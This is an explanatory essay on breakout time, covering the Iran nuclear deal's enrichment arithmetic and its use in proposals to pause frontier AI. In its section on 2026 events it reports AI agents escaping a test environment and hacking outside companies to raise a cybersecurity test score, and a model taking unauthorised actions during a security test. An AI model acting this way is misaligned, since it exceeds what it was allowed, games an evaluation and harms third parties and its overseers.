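# Breakout Time and Reversible Restraint in Frontier AI

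## Why a state that slows AI development asks how fast it could recover

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given date and the work of building their successors. A few companies in the United States and China do nearly all of that work. In 2026, senior staff at several of the American companies said publicly that the world may need a way to slow this work, because AI systems that automate AI research could soon improve faster than people can understand or control them.

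A state that slows its own frontier AI development takes the risk that a rival may press on, openly or while promising to hold back, and reach a military or economic position that the first state cannot then match. The size of that risk depends mostly on how quickly the first state could notice the rival's advance and return its own laboratories to full speed. A government that would notice within weeks and recover soon afterwards can accept a good deal of restraint, but one that would need two years can accept very little unless it starts with a very long lead. Arms-control specialists ask a similar question about nuclear programmes. They measure breakout time, which is the time a state needs to get from its permitted position to a defined dangerous or decisive one once it decides to, and the term is now used in the AI debate as well.

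### What a slowdown stops, and what it leaves running

AI developers train a model by running text, computer code and practice tasks through thousands of chips, which adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until it performs well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training. Inference is the use of the finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to run an agent that writes software for a day. Training and inference both use compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI systems, and much of the equipment can do either job.

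Progress in AI comes from better methods as well as more compute. Researchers find ways to get the same ability out of fewer chips, which the field calls algorithmic progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which presents a proposed US–China slowdown, Scott Alexander warns that a model that takes a city-sized data centre to train today may later take only the hardware of a university laboratory. A developer that is behind can also use distillation, which means putting questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. In April 2026 the White House accused groups based mainly in China of doing this to American systems on an industrial scale, according to Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026). The charge seems to rest on US companies' suspicions, reported in Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale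 Distilling of AI Models* (2026), that Chinese users had opened thousands of fake accounts to gather the answers.

Proposals to slow frontier AI mostly target large training runs and research meant to raise capability; some also limit the production of new chips. They usually let companies keep serving existing models, and they allow safety research because the slowdown is meant to make time for it. How fast a state could recover depends on what it has stopped. A state that has stopped only its largest training runs still has working data centres, paying customers and most of its engineers. It may even end up with more chips than it had before, a reserve that specialists call a compute overhang. A state that has closed its chip factories has much more to rebuild. Because inference continues, a rival can also distil the best public model of a leader that has stopped training.

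### The fear of handing over the lead

The usual objection to restraint is that it hands the lead to whoever does not practise it, which in the United States means China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (summer 2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing alone would cede the frontier to Chinese developers, who are already using open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, to close the gap. That November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that US labs had to keep their lead because it was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

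In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better by cooperating, yet each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Similarly, AI may be safer if everyone slows together, while a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. But two governments may end up racing even if both sincerely prefer to slow down, which the prisoner's dilemma doesn't capture. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, the other responds in kind, and neither can show that its intentions are defensive.

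A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, wrote that Chinese officials worry American firms will build powerful cyber tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. That worry gives the officials a reason to want common rules on misuse. But they also see AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so they will probably speed up their own development at the same time. Even an offer to talk can look like weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators took the American request for AI talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing the race.

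### Four times that decide whether restraint is safe

Suppose a man and a woman are walking the same path, and she is six miles ahead. They agree to camp for the night, but he gets up in the dark and walks on at three miles an hour. He needs two hours to reach her tent, which is the catch-up time. She takes fifty minutes to be sure he is moving (the detection delay), twenty minutes to decide whether to break camp (the decision time), and thirty minutes to pack and start walking (the restart time). When she sets off, he is one mile behind her. If she had slept half an hour longer, he would have passed her before she was ready to leave.

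Governments would measure the same times in weeks, months or years. Catch-up time is how many months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. The detection delay ends only when a government accepts a finding, so it continues while analysts are still arguing over a satellite image. Decision time is how long ministers then take to consult allies, confront the rival, and weigh the danger of resuming against the danger of waiting. Restart time runs from their decision until development is back at full speed, with chips, power and research teams in place.

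The walking analogy understates how quickly a follower in AI could catch up, for two reasons. First, walkers keep a steady pace, but AI progress could accelerate if AI systems do research on their own successors, in the extreme case becoming an intelligence explosion. Second, a follower in AI learns from whatever the leader has published, leaked or left open to distillation, which has no equivalent in the walk. A leader that is six months ahead may therefore have less than six months to react.

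Which of these times matters most depends on whether the slowdown is unilateral or mutual. In a unilateral slowdown, one state holds back while its rival has promised nothing. The rival can advance openly, which makes it easier to watch, and the first state can resume at any time without breaking a promise. The first state's safety depends on its lead and its restart time. In a mutual slowdown, both states promise to hold back, and neither needs to restart if both keep the promise. The danger is that one state defects by advancing its AI capability after agreeing not to, and it will hide this if it can. The detection delay therefore becomes critical, and agreed inspections can shorten it in a way that no unilateral policy can. Resuming is also politically harder, because a government that restarts on a false alarm has itself wrecked the agreement.

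### Why the question became practical in 2026

For years, most calls for a slowdown came from AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios counts both disclosures among the events that built pressure for government action.

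A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes the full text. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and by 4 August more than 1,300 people had signed it, according to congressman Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026).

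Who signed matters more than how many did. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, but a rough tally quoted by thezvi put the signers at about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signers agreed on little beyond the request itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the labs want neutral guidance from Washington for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

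Two of the companies briefly slowed down on their own that summer. Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model during a British government security test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August because of the Hugging Face breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to act at once and set up a mutually agreed pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). The pauses are weak evidence about how a national programme would recover after years of restraint, because each lasted only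 weeks and took place inside a company that kept its chips and staff.

The two governments have not gone as far as the companies' staff. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House, however, Xi urged safeguards, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The visit produced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is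 unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Such a channel may prevent a misunderstanding, but it would do little to shorten the detection delay because it carries only what a government chooses to report.

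The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, did not bring a limit on AI development either. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, and on the same day he said that he would not allow strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported one firmer point, that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. The dialogue he had outlined in a speech nine days earlier covers the exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it contains no commitment to slow development. Washington had tightened its limits on China's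 access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Plan A, a proposal for a mutual slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace nearly all existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training models and selling access to them, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate, until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the most capable humans and spend roughly ten years making AI safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the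 plan's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that labs would have to be open about everything except their model weights.

Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports that the group thinks China might sign because it shares American worries about control and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. The drawback for the United States is that it would give up the chance to stay ahead. Readers of the AI Futures Project announcement disagreed about what to slow. One objected that researchers might discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which inspections of large data centres would miss. Another preferred to restrict the supply of compute severely and let algorithms improve under that constraint, which he guessed could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

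Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the biggest danger of the plan going too slowly is that the deal collapses before it achieves its purpose. He points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades until New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. A government that joined such an agreement would therefore have to plan how to recover its pace of AI development if the treaty openly lapsed, as well as if a rival cheated.

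## How breakout time is calculated and used for nuclear weapons

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting from the uranium and machines it already has. Plutonium can also be used for a bomb, but the estimates that shaped policy concern Iran, whose programme relies on uranium. Breakout time doesn't include the time needed to build a weapon from the material. It therefore measures one part of nuclear latency, a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats latency as a spectrum of technologies and skills. A country with a uranium mine and a research reactor is near the bottom, and one with large enrichment plants, explosives expertise and suitable missiles is near the top.

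The amount of uranium counted as enough for one bomb is set by convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out a state making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, so a significant quantity is about 28 kilograms of metal. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who describes a significant quantity as roughly the amount for one Nagasaki-like weapon.

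Some specialists think the 25-kilogram figure is far too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting it by a factor of about eight, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats the argument. Breakout time would fall in the same proportion, from a year to about six weeks. The Washington Institute says a bomb can use somewhat less than 25 kilograms if large amounts of high explosive compress the uranium. But the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) points out that Iran has never built or tested a bomb and would probably need the full amount or more, because some metal is wasted in manufacture. 25 kilograms seems a fair working figure for an inexperienced state's first bomb.

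### Separative work

Mined uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Iran turns uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers link many in cascades. The uranium that enters a cascade (the feed) leaves in two streams, a product richer in uranium-235 and a depleted waste called tails.

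Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. The idea goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 developed the notion that enriched gas has a value, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* recounts. The value of a batch is its mass multiplied by a function of x, the fraction of uranium-235 in it:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. A plant's separative work is the value of everything that comes out less the value of what went in. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives the equation, in which P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed:

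W = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium to make 27.8 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, which contains one significant quantity, and discards tails at 0.3%. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the plant needs about 6,062 kilograms of feed and leaves 6,035 kilograms of tails. The value function V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869, or about 5,360 SWU. Rounding the product up to 28 kilograms gives about 5,400 SWU.

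If the plant instead starts with uranium enriched to 60% and discards tails at 20%, it needs only 48.6 kilograms of feed and leaves 20.8 kilograms of tails. V is 0.081 for the feed and 0.832 for the tails, so the work is 27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081, or about 62 SWU. This is little more than 1% of the work needed when starting with natural uranium.

The gap arises because enrichment removes most of the unwanted atoms long before the uranium is usable in a weapon. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment, a level suited to power reactors, 26 remain; at 20%, four; at 60%, two for every three atoms of uranium-235. The short last step still depends on earlier work. Making 48.6 kilograms of 60% uranium takes about 6,100 SWU, more than the direct route to a bomb, but a state can do that work slowly and openly, years before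 deciding whether to build a weapon.

Converting enrichment work into time requires knowing how many centrifuges a country has and how much work each one does. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 1 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s, which could do about 5,060 SWU a year. At that rate, Iran would need nearly 13 months to produce enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. The deal also let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. Enriching that stockpile already took about 940 SWU, so starting from it would leave about 4,420 SWU of work.

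| Starting material | Tails | Work for one significant quantity | Time with 5,060 IR-1 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | about 5,360 SWU | nearly 13 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 0.3% | about 4,420 SWU | about 10½ months |
| Uranium at 60% | 20% | about 62 SWU | 4 to 5 days |

These times assume that every centrifuge runs at its rated output from the first day. In practice, Iran would have to rearrange cascades set up for low enrichment, and some centrifuges would break, which would lengthen the time from ten and a half months to roughly a year. Official and private estimates differ mainly because analysts make different guesses about such delays, waste, and how quickly Iran could install more centrifuges.

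### The one-year target in the Iran deal

Iran reached the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with six powers, including the United States, and the European Union also took part. The American negotiators worked backwards from a breakout time of one year, which they were instructed to reach and then hold for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). That article gives the starting breakout time as a matter of weeks. The Arms Control Association estimates that, before an interim deal in 2013, it was two to three months. Iran then had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for a bomb after further enrichment.

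Three limits together produced the one-year breakout time. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s. For fifteen years, it could not enrich above 3.67% or stockpile more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas at that level. According to Defense One, negotiators could allow Iran more uranium if it ran fewer centrifuges, and the breakout time would stay the same. The United States had first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1s, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Accepting more than three times as many made the breakout time depend more on the uranium cap.

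Iran also kept centrifuges in storage, and the critic Kuperman called it "laughable" to think Iran would leave roughly 14,000 spare machines idle during a dash for a bomb. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepts that Iran would use them but argues that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines takes considerable time. How much the spare machines shorten breakout time therefore depends on how quickly engineers can bring them into service. Kuperman's objection would have been much stronger if the limit had let Iran leave them installed and ready to run.

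The year was meant to give other governments time to respond. Inspectors would have to notice the change and report it, and governments would have to agree that it was real. They could then demand that Iran stop, impose sanctions and wait for them to take effect, and use military force as a last resort. A year is long enough to try these steps in order. With only a few weeks, a government that wants to prevent a bomb has few options besides force, and may have to use it before it is sure of the evidence.

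The one-year breakout time was also temporary. The limits on enrichment capacity were due to start expiring in January 2026, after which breakout time would have fallen even if Iran had kept every promise. After seeing Iran's confidential plan for new centrifuges, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington research group that tracks nuclear programmes, lowered its estimate of breakout time by the deal's thirteenth year from six months to four. Critics of the deal could therefore accept the calculations and still object that a one-year breakout time was too short and would not last long enough.

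### From a year to less than a week

Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still assessed its breakout time at about twelve months. That May, Iran began to exceed the limits in announced steps to win relief from the sanctions Washington had restored. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put the time at 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) by late February 2020. The Arms Control Association's estimate for that June was three to six months. Different analysts produced these figures, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain, but breakout time fell by at least half within thirteen months of Iran's first breach.

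Iran then enriched uranium to 20% and later to 60%. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites official American estimates that breakout would take as little as one week in March 2022 and "probably less than one week" in May 2025. Iran had by then installed many more centrifuges, including advanced models, but its stock of 60% uranium alone was enough to explain the shorter breakout time. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the deal could have turned 60% uranium into a bomb's worth in under a week, so restoring the limit on centrifuges without removing that stock would have done almost nothing to lengthen breakout time.

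Removing the uranium stock, by diluting it or shipping it abroad, would not have restored the full year either. State Department officials said that a return to the deal would lengthen breakout time, but to less than twelve months, because Iran had learned from running more sophisticated centrifuges. Iran would have kept that experience, so a limit on equipment can permanently lose some of its value after a single period of non-compliance.

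Breakout time also became shorter than the interval between routine inspections. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify a country's highly enriched uranium every month, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. Enrichment lasting a year would span about a dozen of these checks, but enrichment lasting less than a week could start and finish between two of them.

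### The strikes, the 2026 war and the missing stock

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The Institute for Science and International Security, cited in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), said the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left the plants that housed them with "no identifiable route" to producing weapons-grade uranium. The fate of the uranium Iran had already enriched is less certain. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. That is enough for nine bombs if the waste from further enrichment contains 20% uranium-235, and could be enough for ten if the waste contains less.

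American intelligence agencies then estimated a longer period, the time to a finished weapon. Before the strikes they had put it at about three to six months, according to Stezhensky in *U.S. strikes leave Iran's nuclear timeline largely intact, intelligence finds*. Afterwards they put it at up to a year. Neither figure is comparable with the "less than one week" of May 2025, which covered only the uranium. Comparing that week with the later year would greatly overstate what the bombing achieved.

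The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after the IAEA's director general attended indirect talks between Washington and Tehran in Geneva. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported that after two months of war, the US estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon had not changed, and that the new attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets.

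The fighting gave way to a preliminary peace deal by mid-June (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). In a memorandum with the United States that month, Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. But by late August, Trump was saying that the United States was not negotiating, while Qatar pressed for diplomacy (Ben Ari, 2026, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains*). In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years.

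Throughout this period inspectors have had almost no access. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA states that it cannot give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It also cannot count Iran's centrifuges, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make them. Commercial satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but could not show what the vehicles carried. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium lay under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment.

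As of its latest report, from 13 November 2026, the IAEA still cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September and no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan the day before the first attacks, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

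### Disputes over what the measure leaves out

Once they have weapons-grade uranium gas, engineers must still turn it into metal, machine the metal into a core, surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the device to a missile. In 2015 American intelligence thought these steps would take Iran about a year, and the State Department gave the same figure in 2022. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months", and the estimate in a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 was two years. The Arms Control Association warns that people who mistake breakout time for the time needed to build a bomb overestimate how close the danger is and may attack too early.

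Defenders of breakout time can argue that it covers only enrichment because enrichment needs large plants and uranium that inspectors can weigh, while weapon design is easier to hide and harder to measure. A State Department official called breakout "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks. A government also loses most of its ability to intervene once the uranium has left a known plant, even if the bomb is months away. Weapon work can also overlap with enrichment. The 2015 assessment assumed that Iran would do both at once, so a year for each meant about a year in total. That assumption matters more now because enrichment no longer takes a year and so no longer determines the total time. With 60% uranium already available, nearly all the remaining time is for weapon work, which breakout time excludes.

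Breakout time is also criticized for measuring only the time needed to produce material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association doubts that any state would risk sanctions or war for a single untested device, and argued in 2020 that a plan to build several would take longer and so be more likely to be discovered. This argument was sound for a country with low-enriched uranium, but it was much weaker by June 2025, when enriching Iran's whole stock of 60% uranium to weapons grade would have taken about 560 SWU, or about six weeks on the 5,060 centrifuges allowed by the deal.

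Breakout time measures a state's capability, not its intentions. Iran's breakout time fell sharply in 2019 and 2020, but American officials saw no decision to build a bomb, and in 2025 they still judged that Iran was not building one. The Arms Control Association says this shows that it is still possible to influence leaders' decisions about building a bomb when breakout time is short. Limits on capability still have an advantage over assurances about intentions, because inspectors can verify the limits by counting centrifuges, while leaders can change their minds. The evidence from Iran supports using breakout time to plan a response, but gives little reason to treat it as a forecast of whether a state will build a bomb.

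The most serious dispute is about secret plants. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, where inspectors would be watching. Iran could instead make the material at hidden sites without outsiders knowing it had started, which specialists call "sneak-out." The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government itself judged Iran more likely to use covert facilities, so the official figure measured the route the government considered less likely. Before the deal was complete, the Foreign Policy Research Institute argued that Washington was not demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out a large store of undeclared centrifuges.

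According to Defense One, a state using only secret sites would need much longer, because it could not use its declared centrifuges and uranium. The Iran nuclear deal also included monitoring meant to catch a covert programme early, and IAEA and American officials said they were confident of detecting one. Neither has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment in Iran. But their confidence rested partly on access that Iran withdrew in 2021, and *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) concluded that inspectors had become less able to detect the diversion of equipment to undeclared sites.

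Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium also makes sneak-out faster. A hidden hall of 500 IR-1 centrifuges would need almost eleven years to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium, but only about six weeks from 60% uranium. Some later Iranian centrifuges do 3 to 5 SWU a year, and a hundred of those could make a bomb's worth from 60% uranium in about two months. A hall that small could fit inside a tunnel. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme, but does not report enrichment there. Once a state has highly enriched uranium that inspectors cannot locate, sneak-out may take little longer than breakout.

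Calculating breakout time requires knowing how much uranium a country has and how many of its centrifuges work. Inspectors no longer know either figure for Iran. Analysts can still calculate how long a plant of a given size would take to enrich 60% uranium to weapons grade, and intelligence agencies may know things that the IAEA does not, but the Congressional Research Service describes the current assessed timeline for weaponization as unclear. The June 2025 strikes may well have lengthened the true breakout time by destroying centrifuges, but they also led to the withdrawal of the inspectors whose measurements had allowed outsiders to estimate it.

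## What breakout would mean for AI, and where the nuclear comparison fails

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, a proposal circulated for an AI pause modelled on the Iran deal. Governments would decide which capabilities no AI system should have, then limit models and chip stocks so that a country breaking the agreement would still need years to build such a system. American negotiators of the Iran deal also worked backwards from a target, which was one year, but they had a formula for calculating breakout time in months from uranium and centrifuges. There is no accepted formula like this for AI, and no agreed equivalent of the bomb.

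### A limit set by distance from danger

The proposal's author rejects the usual ways of limiting AI development: freezing every company at its current level, letting the laggards catch up with the leader and stopping there, forbidding models above a dangerous level of capability, or capping the chips that a company may hold or use in one training run. None of these limits accounts for how quickly someone could get from the permitted point to a dangerous one. A model at 80% of the dangerous level may be harmless in itself, yet help researchers so much with the remaining 20% that a defector finishes before anyone notices.

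Two capabilities count as dangerous. One is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human help. The other is the ability to carry out a biological attack on people, for instance by helping someone create and release a new virus. A skilled team with ample resources should need at least two to three years to reach either one from permitted models. The author wants to be confident of one year, which would give slow institutions time to react, and treats the rest as a margin for error. Breakout might take only a third of the planned time, which would leave one year if the pause was designed for three, but only four months if it was designed for one.

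The author estimated that full self-improvement was one to two years away at the pace of September 2026, so a freeze at the existing frontier would already fall short of the two-year minimum. The author would therefore destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, but calls this choice a gut instinct. Even then, developers could start from the best open-weight models, which were six to eight months behind. Adding those months to the earlier estimate gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, which meets the minimum only if self-improvement was towards the far end of the original range. This estimate is still generous, because engineers who have built a model once can rebuild it faster, just as Iran kept what it had learned from its advanced centrifuges.

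Fewer chips would also lengthen the breakout time. The author guesses that a pause which permits GPT-6 and some number of chips might be about as safe as one which permits the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many. There is no calculation behind this guess, but an economic model offers a way to make one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability, F, from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress depends on how capable the current AI is and on how much compute, C, goes into research:

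speed of progress = θ · e^(ρF) · √C

Gan sets ρ so that research at the top of the scale goes ten times as fast as at the bottom with the same chips, and chooses θ so that a leader at full speed, with compute doubling every six months, covers the whole scale in 18 months. If a cap holds compute constant instead, the time from a permitted level F to the top is:

T = (e^(−ρF) − e^(−ρ)) / (ρθ√C)

With Gan's values, θ√C starts at 0.0123 a month and ρ is 2.303. The table shows the formula's results for four permitted levels, rounded to the nearest month.

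| Strongest permitted model | Starting stock of chips | Half the chips | A quarter of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the scale | 32 months | 45 months | 63 months |
| A quarter of the way up | 16 months | 23 months | 33 months |
| Halfway up | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| Three quarters of the way up | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months |

Because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, governments would have to remove three quarters of the chips to double the breakout time. A two-year breakout time would require cutting the chips to about a tenth if governments permitted a model halfway up the scale, but only to just under half if they stopped a quarter of the way up. A late pause therefore requires much deeper cuts than an early one. The square root and the tenfold acceleration are both assumptions, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off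 but shouldn't be used to set a real limit. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, halving the chips would double the time.

The limit would also have to change. Suppose the strongest permitted model is 20% better than its predecessor, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The author thinks the authority in charge should then consider ordering that model deleted and lowering the limit to its predecessor's level. If a rogue developer released weights above the limit, the authority could not recall them, so it would reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

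How often this would happen depends on how well a pause can suppress research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 20% gain arrives about every two months. The breakout-time proposal includes a ban on research into more efficient algorithms, and its author expects the ban to stop most of that research. If the ban worked only half as well as hoped, governments could still have to decide several times a year whether to delete a leading model, each time at the expense of the company that sells it. The Iran deal, by contrast, could fix its limits for ten or fifteen years because the work needed to enrich uranium does not change.

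### No agreed quantity marks the danger

Specialists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needs differ by a factor of about eight, but they are all in kilograms, and inspectors can weigh the material. Neither of the dangerous capabilities in the AI proposal has a unit of measurement. Testers can ask a model to do parts of the work involved in a biological attack or in AI research, but they then have to judge how close the model is to doing all of it.

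Most draft agreements therefore limit compute, which inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that favours a long halt, set their limits low because, they concede, "nobody knows what scale of training" would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* adds a ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23. At least two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were already trained using four to five times the 10^24 limit.

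Limits of this kind also imply a breakout time. The MIRI draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But under a fixed FLOP limit, breakout time would shrink as algorithms improved. If they kept improving threefold a year, the same cluster could match today's two-year run in eight months after one year of progress, and in under three months after two.

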